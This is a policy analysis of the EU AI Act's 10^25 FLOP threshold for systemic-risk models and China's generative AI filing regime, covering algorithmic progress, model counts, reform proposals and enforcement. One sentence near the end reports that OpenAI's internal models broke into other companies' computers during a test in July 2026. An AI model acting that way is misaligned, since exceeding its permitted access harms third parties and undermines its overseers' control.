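The 10^25 FLOP threshold can miss models that belong in the stricter tier or include models that don't. By spring 2025 the Commission saw evidence of both errors. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said developers had probably trained large numbers of models above the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. Regnier added that the threshold should change over time and that capability tests should supplement it.

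### Capable models below the threshold

According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), estimates of algorithmic progress range from a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 per year, measured as the reduction in compute needed for a given level of performance. If a model needed 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, a developer could match it three years later with about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the slower rate, or 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP at the faster rate. The latter is below even the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. The true rate is hard to establish because experiments at the scale of the leading models are prohibitively expensive, as Erben and colleagues point out.

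But matching a 2023 model does not put a new model in the Act's stricter tier, because the standard for comparison is the most advanced models. Their developers benefit from the same efficiency improvements, which the industry has so far mostly used to train larger models rather than to reduce compute. The threshold therefore misses a high-impact model only if a developer gets close to the current frontier with far less compute than its rivals. DeepSeek-V3, trained with a third of the threshold compute, is the obvious candidate.

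Post-training can also improve a model with little compute. Specialised fine-tuning raised the score of a model with only 125 million parameters to 63 per cent on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, where strong results once required far larger models. A good score on one benchmark doesn't show that a small model is generally capable, and Erben and colleagues note that small models seem less flexible than larger ones. But they also cite research suggesting that reasoning improves across a broader range of tests from about 1.6 billion parameters. By the standard formula, training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a hundredth of the threshold for systemic-risk models.

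If companies stopped training larger base models and relied instead on post-training that uses little compute, the threshold would stop working altogether. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, because training compute was still growing fast. Later evidence is less clear. After the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025, many people concluded that larger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile, although Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that the race to scale up isn't over. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still estimates that frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year. Yet the largest run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is for xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly since then, or companies no longer disclose enough for outsiders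 to measure them.

Distillation leaves a further gap, because the compute used to train a parent model does not count towards the smaller model's total. Its effect can't be expressed as a single yearly rate, since the gain depends on the parent and on how much of its output the developer uses. OpenAI's o3-mini is a likely example of a capable model below the threshold, whether or not distillation was the reason. Epoch AI thinks its training compute was probably less than 10^25 FLOP, because the model is small. But in the Joint Research Centre's comparison, it did far better on the hardest mathematics problems than o1-preview, an early version of a larger model.

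### Capability from more inference

Extra inference compute can raise a model's capability without adding to its training compute at all. One method is to have the model attempt a problem many times. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

This works best when the answers are easy to check, for example by running a program the model has written. It also takes very little compute for any one user. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 performs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token at inference, so 50 attempts of 10,000 tokens each take about 3.7 × 10^16 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 270 million such requests.

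*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses hypothetical figures to show how a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 with repeated attempts or longer reasoning. The paper also cites Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways around a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of inference. The Commission's guidelines address part of this problem by requiring developers to count the compute behind any existing parameters they build on, but inference after release is not counted.

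Inference is also becoming much more plentiful. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The same money therefore buys far more attempts, or far longer reasoning, than it did a year earlier.

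Benchmarks don't fully solve this problem, because a model's score depends on how much inference the tester allows. R1's poor result in the Joint Research Centre's comparison illustrates this. A regulator that wanted to replace the compute threshold with a capability test would first have to set an inference budget.

### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It lists another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might be above it. It found candidates by examining recent releases, benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models. It counts a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one.

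Many of the estimates are rough. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI may infer the compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute it knew, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the threshold. The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as o1, because their scores also reflect the extra compute they use during inference. That weakens one of the checks regulators might use to find undeclared training runs.

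The list stops in about mid-2025 and omits Grok 4, so 33 is a minimum for December 2026. Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor's blog, attributed two conflicting counts to Epoch AI in spring 2026, 12 models on 20 April and more than 30 on 2 May, without a working link to either. Twelve cannot be the number of models if Epoch AI had already found 33 by mid-2025. It may be the number of developers, since the 33 models come from 12 of them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection, Saudi Aramco, and China's ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu.

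Several of these models now look ordinary. Mistral Large and Aramco's Metabrain were each trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2. Grok 4 used roughly 50 times as much.

Forecasts show the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rising quickly, but they differ on how far. Erben and colleagues projected the number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a much narrower range for a later date.

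| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | About 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

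The figure of 2,007 suggests how uncertain that projection was. It is more than six times the top of the range Kumar and Manning gave for a date over two years later.

For its forecast, Epoch AI first estimates the size of the largest future training run from investment, the price of computing power and the length of the run. It then assumes that the sizes of other models' training runs, relative to the largest, will be distributed much as they were between 2010 and 2024, with some adjustment for how many companies stay near the frontier. The forecast includes only notable models with a new training run, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would count as one. It could be too high if pre-training has slowed, or too low if regulators count modified versions separately.

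These totals somewhat overstate the regulator's workload. They are cumulative, so they include models that companies have since withdrawn. A company can also use one safety framework for all its models, and the Code of Practice has lighter rules for a model that is no more capable than an established safe one. Even so, 103 to 306 models would be about three to eight for each of the 36 people working in the responsible Commission unit in August 2026.

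### Compute as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker set out a broad case against compute thresholds in 2024. Heim and Koessler defended them the same year as a way to select models for closer attention. Heim is also one of the authors of the Joint Research Centre's study, so the two defences are not independent. The study answers five of Hooker's objections:

| Hooker's objection | Reply from Erben and colleagues | Does the reply succeed? |
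|---|---|---|
| Smaller models often outperform larger ones | The Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold | Partly, because the Commission has to find the model first |
| Neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific basis | Use compute to select a limited number of leading models | Only if the threshold keeps moving with those models |
| The rules don't explain how to count compute for newer designs | Count from the chips and standardise the formula | Largely, now that the Commission has published its method |
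| Data quality and better techniques matter too | Adjust the threshold as they improve | Poorly |
| A fixed number soon becomes outdated | Keep the threshold under continuous review | Only if the Commission actually changes it |

The reply on data quality is weak because it conflicts with the rest of the study. If better data lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, adjusting for it means lowering the threshold. Erben and colleagues advise against lowering it except as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models.

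Their general defence is stronger. They accept that compute does not measure risk and want the regulator to use it only to decide which models to examine. This answers the complaint that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP isn't necessarily dangerous. Providers in the stricter tier must assess whether their model is dangerous, and they can contest the classification if the model is unremarkable.

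However, this defence works much better for models above the threshold than for those below it. A provider has a strong reason to point out that its model was wrongly included, but little incentive to report that it was wrongly excluded, even if it knows the model is highly capable. The Commission then has to discover the model through its own tests, the scientific panel or a complaint.

Erben and colleagues do not answer the objection about inference. They consider inference after release outside the scope of a threshold for developers, because a model's users decide how much of it to buy. They would count inference only when it is part of training. That is a reasonable limit for a measure of training, but it means the threshold cannot detect a model that becomes dangerous when someone runs it at great expense.

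Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still needed as a first screen but that rules for inference must be added. *Beyond Training* rates 20 possible ways to monitor models in use, verify claims about them or enforce limits. One is to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Major companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of the 20, although that doesn't mean a regulator could rely on it. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five.

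None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, and controls at a cloud company don't affect people who run a model on their own computers. Checking customers who run models is also harder than checking those who train them, because a cloud company may handle a huge number of small automated requests instead of a few long jobs. Monitoring individual requests also raises privacy problems. For now, these mechanisms could supplement the threshold but not replace it.

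### Should the threshold go up or down?

Whether 10^25 FLOP is still the right threshold depends on its purpose. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover every model with a certain level of capability, but the growth of training runs is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading models. The table shows what each aim would imply three years after the negotiators settled on 10^25.

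| Aim | Assumption | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the same capability as in 2023 | Algorithmic progress of 5.3 times a year | 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Cover the same capability as in 2023 | Algorithmic progress of 1.8 times a year | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Keep the same ratio to the largest known run | Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2023, Grok 4 now | 10^26 FLOP |
| Keep pace with the trend in frontier training | Growth of 5 times a year | 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP |

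The third row uses Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of 2023 on its list. The original threshold of 10^25 FLOP was a fifth of that estimate, and 10^26 is a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours covering the leading ones. But some dangers do not depend on a model's rank. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as useful for that purpose after a competitor releases a better model. The danger may still fall as society adapts, for instance if software companies fix the faults that models can exploit or defenders start using AI themselves. Erben and colleagues count such adaptation as a reason to raise the threshold, but it is also a reason to check whether the defences exist before raising it.

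Limited staff is another argument for a higher threshold, because regulators can examine either a few models thoroughly or many superficially. Erben and colleagues prefer thorough examination of a few. Their approach depends on training compute continuing to grow faster than algorithms improve, so that the leading models remain easy to identify by size. Epoch AI's figures cast some doubt on this, because the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, 5.3 times a year, is slightly above the growth rate of training compute.

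### The main proposals

#### A threshold of 10^26 FLOP

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, because they think the current one covers too many models, including earlier ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate of training compute, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain above the threshold. Claude Opus 4 might also fall below it, because its plausible range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

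Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove many ordinary models, but also GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, roughly as many as it had found above 10^25 by mid-2025. Raising the threshold once would therefore delay growth in the number of covered models by about a year and a half.

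#### A threshold tied to the largest training run

The threshold could instead be a fixed fraction of the largest known run, such as a tenth. With Grok 4 as the reference, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold tied to the largest run to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, close to the number Erben and colleagues think a regulator should examine. Epoch AI's median forecast is 11 such models in 2030, with scenarios from 3 to 56.

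A moving threshold would make planning difficult. Suppose a company is training a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold, when a competitor announces a run of 10^27. The threshold rises to 10^26, and the first company's model drops out of the stricter tier unchanged. A company could also exaggerate its compute to raise the threshold for its smaller models, or keep a large run secret to keep the threshold low for its rivals. The formula would still not account for algorithmic progress.

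*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Act requires the Commission to update the threshold but provides no formula for doing so automatically. It is unclear whether the Commission could introduce one without amending the Act.

#### Regular reviews

If the Commission reviewed the threshold twice a year, it could consider how many models exceed it, their measured capabilities and evidence of algorithmic progress. If the largest training runs grow five-fold a year, they grow by a factor of about 2.2 between reviews, so the Commission would have to allow for that growth when setting each threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing non-binding projections so that companies can plan. Elsewhere in the study, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could respond faster to a breakthrough but would give companies less warning.

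The EU's procedure is a poor fit for either schedule. The Parliament and the Council can take up to six months to object to a delegated act, so a change proposed after one review might not take effect until the next one is due. An annual change, with a clear forecast of the following year's threshold, seems more realistic.

#### Rules based on the company

The stricter duties could instead apply to companies that spend or earn more than a certain amount on AI, regardless of each model's training compute. This would cover distilled models, internal models and models that use a lot of compute at inference. It would also suit companies that update their models continuously, and it fits the Code of Practice, which already requires a company-wide safety framework. California's 2025 law on frontier models combines a 10^26 FLOP threshold with a revenue test for its strictest duties.

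The main weakness of a test based on company spending is that a small company can develop an exceptional model. Such a test might have missed DeepSeek, while a large company with mediocre models would have extra duties for no good reason. Spending is also harder to define than compute. Erben and colleagues put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at roughly $7 million, well below the Commission's estimate of tens of millions, and note that there is no standard way to treat salaries and failed experiments. Hardware improvements alone cut the cost of a given amount of compute by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a limit in euros would need regular changes too. The EU would also have to amend the Act, because Article 51 classifies models, not companies.

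Of these options, adjusting the threshold each year based on the size of the largest training runs looks the most practical. It would be safer once the Commission has shown that it can find and designate capable models below the threshold, because each increase raises the number of capable models below it.

### The dispute over raising it

France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. France has an obvious interest because Mistral, a French company, is the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list. Both Mistral models on the list are estimated to have used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so a tenfold increase in the threshold would take them out of the automatic presumption.

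In July 2025, safety experts who had helped draft the risk-related parts of the Code of Practice also called for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). They wanted far more staff for the AI Office and a new team to study future developments. These requests suggest they wanted to concentrate supervision on the most capable models rather than weaken it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code, supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut their classification. The Act already allows this in exceptional cases, so he presumably wanted an easier route.

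The political climate also favoured a higher threshold. In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had cited the rules for general-purpose models as an example of regulation that holds back innovation. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had promised to cut red tape. Out-Law noted that a higher threshold would fit that promise, while a lower one would reflect what DeepSeek had achieved with less compute.

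The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, but it preferred to keep that question separate from its broader simplification of digital rules. It planned to brief the member states at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

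The amending law of July 2026 kept the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and no delegated act appears to have changed it by early December. A company that decides today to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP must therefore still notify the Commission within two weeks, even though xAI used about 25 times as much compute for Grok 4.

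## China's trigger: services that can influence public opinion

Under China's Interim Measures, a provider's duties depend on its service, not on training compute. A provider has basic duties if the public in mainland China can use its service, and must also file if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

### Which services the Measures cover

Article 22 of the Chinese central government's text defines a provider as any organisation or individual that offers a service generating text, images, audio, video or other content. This includes services offered through an API, an interface that lets other software call the model. Zou and Zhang report criticism that the definition is too broad because it covers both foundation model developers and companies that only run an application.

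Because the Measures exclude research and internal use, a bank can give its staff an AI assistant without becoming a provider. It becomes one if it puts the same assistant in its customer app. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) of the law firm Han Kun write in *平衡与发展* that the exclusion greatly reduces the compliance burden during model development. It also reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI to make their own work more efficient.

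Every provider within the scope, whether or not it has to file, must label generated images and video, handle complaints, and stop and report illegal content. Article 9 also makes the provider responsible for what its service generates, as if it had produced the content itself. Zou and Zhang say this was the first time Chinese rules had treated AI service providers as content producers. Earlier rules generally made a service provider liable for other people's content only if it knew, or should have known, about the infringement. That rule is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the provider's own model writes the answers.

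### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC's April 2023 draft was stricter than the final text in most respects. The table compares the two, using the translation of the draft by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The law firm Zhong Lun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023) shows the two Chinese versions side by side.

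| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products and serving the public | Services to the public only, with an explicit exclusion for research and internal use |
| Sources of training data | The provider is responsible for their legality | The provider must use data and base models from lawful sources |
| Copyright in training data | The data must not contain infringing content | The provider must not infringe other people's rights |
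| Quality of training data | The provider must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | The provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of answers | Generated content must be true and accurate | The provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Security assessment | Every provider, before serving the public | Only providers whose services meet the public-opinion test |
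| Illegal answers | The provider must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | The provider must stop and remove them, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' identity | The provider must ask for real identities | The provider must sign a service agreement with registered users |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that other laws do not cover | None in the Measures, though other laws still apply |

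The change in scope may be smaller than it looks. The English translation of the draft lists research and development separately from services to the public, which suggests that the rules would have applied to a laboratory with no users. But the Chinese sentence can also mean developing or using generative AI products to serve the public. On that reading, the final text mainly removed an ambiguity. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) describes the new exclusion as a clarification.

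The change on training data matters more, because a developer that trains on trillions of tokens cannot ensure that all of them are true and objective, and much ordinary text, such as fiction, was never meant to be. Under the final text, developers must make an effort to meet that standard but need not guarantee it. The final text is also more lenient on copyright. Under the draft, a single infringing document in the training data would have been a breach. The final wording leaves open whether training on a protected work infringes the owner's rights at all.

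The final text also restored the public-opinion test, so that only services meeting it need a security assessment. Slaughter and May say this tightened the draft's requirement, but based on the wording alone, the final text covers fewer services than the draft.

The final rules are stricter than the draft in some ways. They added a duty for providers to report illegal content to the authorities, and Article 20, which lets the CAC have other bodies block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

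### Why the CAC softened the draft

The consultation closed on 10 May 2023. According to the order that issued the Measures (2023), the CAC approved them at an internal meeting on 23 May, and six other government bodies then agreed. The order is dated 10 July, but the CAC published it on 13 July, so sources give different dates of issue.

Duan, Cai and Jin say that the CAC drew widely on public comments. According to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, the lighter wording probably resulted from consultation with industry. The article gives the three-month retraining deadline as an example of a costly rule that was dropped. Zou and Zhang place more weight on economic policy, citing the legal scholar Wang Liming, who argued that China's greatest danger was falling behind technologically.

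The text supports both explanations. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the ministries responsible for science and industry also signed the final version, which names the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as one of its legal bases. This evidence is indirect, however, and doesn't show which company or ministry obtained which change.

### Where the public-opinion test comes from

The test comes from China's 2018 rules for forums, live streams and other online services where people can address a large audience or organise a group.

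*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) explains how China came to regulate algorithms. The news app Toutiao used algorithms to choose stories for each reader, which threatened the Communist Party's ability to decide what news people saw. In response, the CAC and three other bodies issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021. These created an algorithm registry, in which companies had to record algorithms that could affect public opinion or mobilise people. Face-swapping videos prompted further rules in 2022 on "deep synthesis", the generation or alteration of media by AI, and these extended the registry. Information control was a central goal of both sets of rules and of the 2023 draft on generative AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

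This history explains why the test doesn't depend on a model's size. A small model can write political messages for millions of people, while a very large one that works only on protein structures will influence few opinions.

### How broadly regulators apply it

The Measures do not define public-opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity, and they set no minimum number of users. Unlike forum users, chatbot users normally talk to the service alone, so a narrow reading of these terms might exclude a private writing assistant. A broad reading would include almost anything that answers questions from the public.

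The evidence supports the broad reading. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven generative AI services that run directly on phones had completed filing, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2026). They included Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI and services from Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo. Phone assistants are very different from the forums and live streams in the 2018 rules.

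In *Cybersecurity 2026*, the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe filing as a duty of generative AI providers in general and do not discuss the public-opinion test as a separate condition. A company that offers its own model to the public therefore takes a considerable risk if it decides for itself that the test does not apply.

The filing list is weaker evidence than a published interpretation would be. Some providers may have filed as a precaution, so a service's presence on the list does not prove that the CAC considered it able to influence public opinion.

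China does use a numerical threshold for one type of service. Yin and colleagues report that, under separate rules in force since 15 July 2026, AI companions that imitate human interaction must undergo a security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. The EU also considers a model's reach, but its figure of 10,000 refers to the business users of a model rather than the users of a service.

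### Filing step by step

The Interim Measures deal with filing in a single article and leave out most of the procedure. In practice, a provider goes through five steps:

1. **Self-assessment.** The provider, or an outside company that it hires, checks the training data, the model's answers and the service's security measures. The national standard supplies the tests and their pass marks.
2. **Application.** The provider submits the assessment to the CAC's office in its province. It adds an application form, the user agreement, the rules it gave to people who labelled its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
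3. **Provincial review.** Officials check the documents and test the model themselves, usually through an account that the provider opens for them. They can send the application back for corrections.
4. **National review.** The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC, which can ask for further changes. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number.
5. **Publication.** The CAC adds the service to its public list. The provider must display the model's name and its number prominently in the product or on its details page.

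According to Yin and colleagues, the filings require developers to disclose to the authorities the core of their systems for managing risk, protecting data, keeping records, moderating content and supervising the AI. Much of this would also appear in a safety framework or model report under the EU's Code of Practice. But the Code lets a company release its model without waiting for a reply, whereas a Chinese provider normally waits for a filing number.

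A filing seems to cover a service in a particular setting, not a model wherever it runs. Apple's earlier filing was for phones. In November 2026 Apple Intelligence completed a filing to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### Registration and algorithm filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China offers a shorter procedure, called registration, for applications that directly call someone else's filed model, through an API or otherwise. The local office handles the registration, and the application does not need a new national review. For example, a travel company can register a trip-planning chatbot that sends users' questions to a filed model. If the company trains its own model for the chatbot, it has to file. The notice does not specify which procedure applies when a company retrains a filed model before using it.

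Algorithm filing is a separate, older procedure based on the 2021 rules. The company tells the CAC what its service does, what type of algorithm it uses and how it assessed the algorithm, and must report changes within ten days, as Zou and Zhang explain.

| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | A public generative AI service with its own model | Provincial office, then the national CAC |
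| Registration | An application that directly calls a filed model | Local office |
| Algorithm filing | Algorithms that recommend, rank or generate content | National CAC |

One product may need more than one type of filing. Yin and colleagues give the example of a product with a generative model, which needs a generative AI filing, and search and ranking algorithms, which need algorithm filings. Elsewhere, they say that generative algorithms also need an algorithm filing, so their example probably omits an algorithm filing for the generative model. The 2022 rules on deep synthesis support this stricter interpretation, because they already covered AI that generates text, images, audio and video.

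The legal basis for these separate procedures is unclear. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment, but the only filing it refers to is algorithm filing under the 2021 rules. Zou and Zhang therefore discuss the article as a duty to file algorithms. But the CAC treats generative AI filing as a separate procedure under the Measures and publishes its own list for it.

### Is filing a licence?

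The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an* (备案), means placing something on record. In theory, a company that files is telling the authority what it is doing, not asking for permission as it would when applying for a licence. It is disputed whether generative AI filing amounts to licensing in practice.

The formal case against calling the filing requirement a licence is strong. Article 17 does not mention approval. Article 23 covers administrative permits separately and requires one only where another law or administrative regulation does. China's Administrative Licensing Law also bars ministries from creating licences through their own rules, such as the Interim Measures. If the CAC openly called filing a licence, it would invite the objection that it had no power to create one.

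Read literally, the Measures could also allow a provider to launch first and file afterwards. The April draft required an assessment and filing "before" a provider served the public, but Article 17 no longer contains that word. Under the 2021 rules, a company has ten working days after starting its service to file an algorithm.

In practice, filing works like a licence for a provider with its own model, whatever the Measures call it. Officials test a service before its release and can withhold a filing number, and they can take down a service that has none. App stores also check for a filing. Registration is closer to an ordinary record, because the CAC has already reviewed the underlying model.

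The distinction between a filing and a licence still matters when an application is refused or stalls. An authority that refuses a licence must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision. A provider whose filing has stalled is in a weaker position, because the CAC can say it hasn't refused the filing.

### How many services have filed

The CAC publishes its totals about every two months. The table combines its latest notice with earlier figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and two Yicai reports, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

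| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | Calculated from 72 new filings and 49 new registrations in Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

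In 2025, 446 services completed filing and 330 applications completed registration. In the first ten months of 2026 there were 497 filings and 520 registrations, so registration is now the more common procedure. September and October accounted for 224 of those registrations. More companies now seem to be building on filed models instead of developing their own.

Local totals vary widely. Shanghai had registered 211 applications by 3 August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). That was more than a quarter of the national total at the end of that month. Guangdong, the home province of Tencent and Huawei, had registered only 47 by 20 April. The difference may reflect where application developers are based or how firmly local offices insist on registration.

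These figures count only completed cases, so an outsider cannot use them to calculate a refusal rate or judge how strict the procedure is. They also can't be compared directly with the 33 models that Epoch AI found above the EU's threshold, because several Chinese services can use the same model.

### Enforcement

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI. The first phase covered providers that had not filed or registered, as well as weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated content and the deliberate corruption of training data. According to Merits & Tree, by July officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and had removed over 6 million items of illegal content and nine open-source datasets.

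The figure of 14,000 is more than ten times the number of filed services, but it does not show how many providers had failed to file, because the published summary combines all violations. The summary also does not separate permanent closures from orders to correct a fault.

The campaign also put more responsibility on app stores. Huawei added a check for generative AI filings and content labels to its store's review process. Such checks may enforce filing more effectively than individual penalties, because they deny unfiled apps a main route to users without the CAC having to find those apps.

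Yin and colleagues say that the CAC is most likely to take down an unfiled service if it has many users or generates illegal content. They also mention that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, was criminally prosecuted over pornographic content. That case shows that liability for generated content can be criminal, but it was not a prosecution for failing to file.

Under Article 21 of the Measures, penalties normally come from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. If none of them applies, the authorities can issue a warning, publicly criticise the provider or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

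### A large training run with no public service

A company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP can use it internally for years, for instance to write software and design its next model, without notifying the CAC, assessing the model or filing it under the Interim Measures. It has to file only when it opens a service such as a chatbot to the public.

Even a small model can require the full procedure. MiniCPM5-1B, from the Chinese start-up ModelBest, has one billion parameters. A phone maker that uses a model of this size for a public assistant will probably have to file the assistant. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model in the world when it came out in July 2026, but its size alone creates no duty.

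The Measures do not specify whether publishing an open model's parameters counts as providing a service. A developer could argue that the duties belong to whoever builds a public service with the model, because a downloaded file generates nothing until someone runs it. This question matters less in practice for now because most large Chinese developers also run their own chatbots.

The Measures have some influence on training. A company that plans to release a service will need training data from lawful sources, and under Article 19 officials can ask about the sources, size and types of that data. A sensible developer therefore keeps records from the start. But this influence is limited to companies that expect to serve the public, and it concerns their data rather than what their models may be able to do.

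China also applies a public-opinion test to some research before any service exists. Trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require an additional expert review for the development of algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness, regardless of the amount of compute.

This arrangement makes sense for a regulator mainly concerned with what people read, because a model without an audience cannot influence public opinion. It is much less suited to dangers that arise before release. An internal model could break into other companies' computers during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, or help an employee carry out a cyberattack. Chinese criminal and cybersecurity law would still apply afterwards, but the Interim Measures would not have required anyone to check for the danger beforehand.

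### Proposals for tiers by compute or capability

Chinese scholars and officials have proposed ways to close this gap, but none of their proposals has created a binding compute threshold.

In August 2023 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank that often takes part in lawmaking, published a model AI law. It would require a government permit for AI in the higher-risk categories on a "negative list" and only a filing for other AI. This would make the distinction between filing and licensing much clearer than it is now. A large training run would need a permit only if it fell into one of the listed categories.

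A 2024 draft law by a group of legal scholars, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, comes closer to the EU's approach. It would place extra safety duties on "critical AI", which includes foundation models that reach a certain level of compute, parameters or use. The authorities would set those levels. A model could therefore qualify because of its compute, much as under the EU's threshold, or because it is widely used.

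A national standards committee and partner bodies published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. It proposes grading AI risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. The framework describes five levels of risk, from low to extremely severe, but gives no test score or FLOP count that would put a model in a particular level. It is guidance and is not legally binding.

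Regulators already have some room to introduce tiers, because Article 16 of the Interim Measures requires them to develop rules or guidelines for different types and grades of generative AI. They could use it to require more tests for the most capable services offered to the public. They would probably need a different legal basis to regulate models used only inside a company, because Article 2 excludes such models from the Measures.

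A national AI law could provide that basis. The State Council, China's central government, put one on its legislative plan in June 2023. Zou and Zhang expected it could still take a few years. According to Merits & Tree, the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up the process. The commission repeated the promise on 3 November and said that China would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

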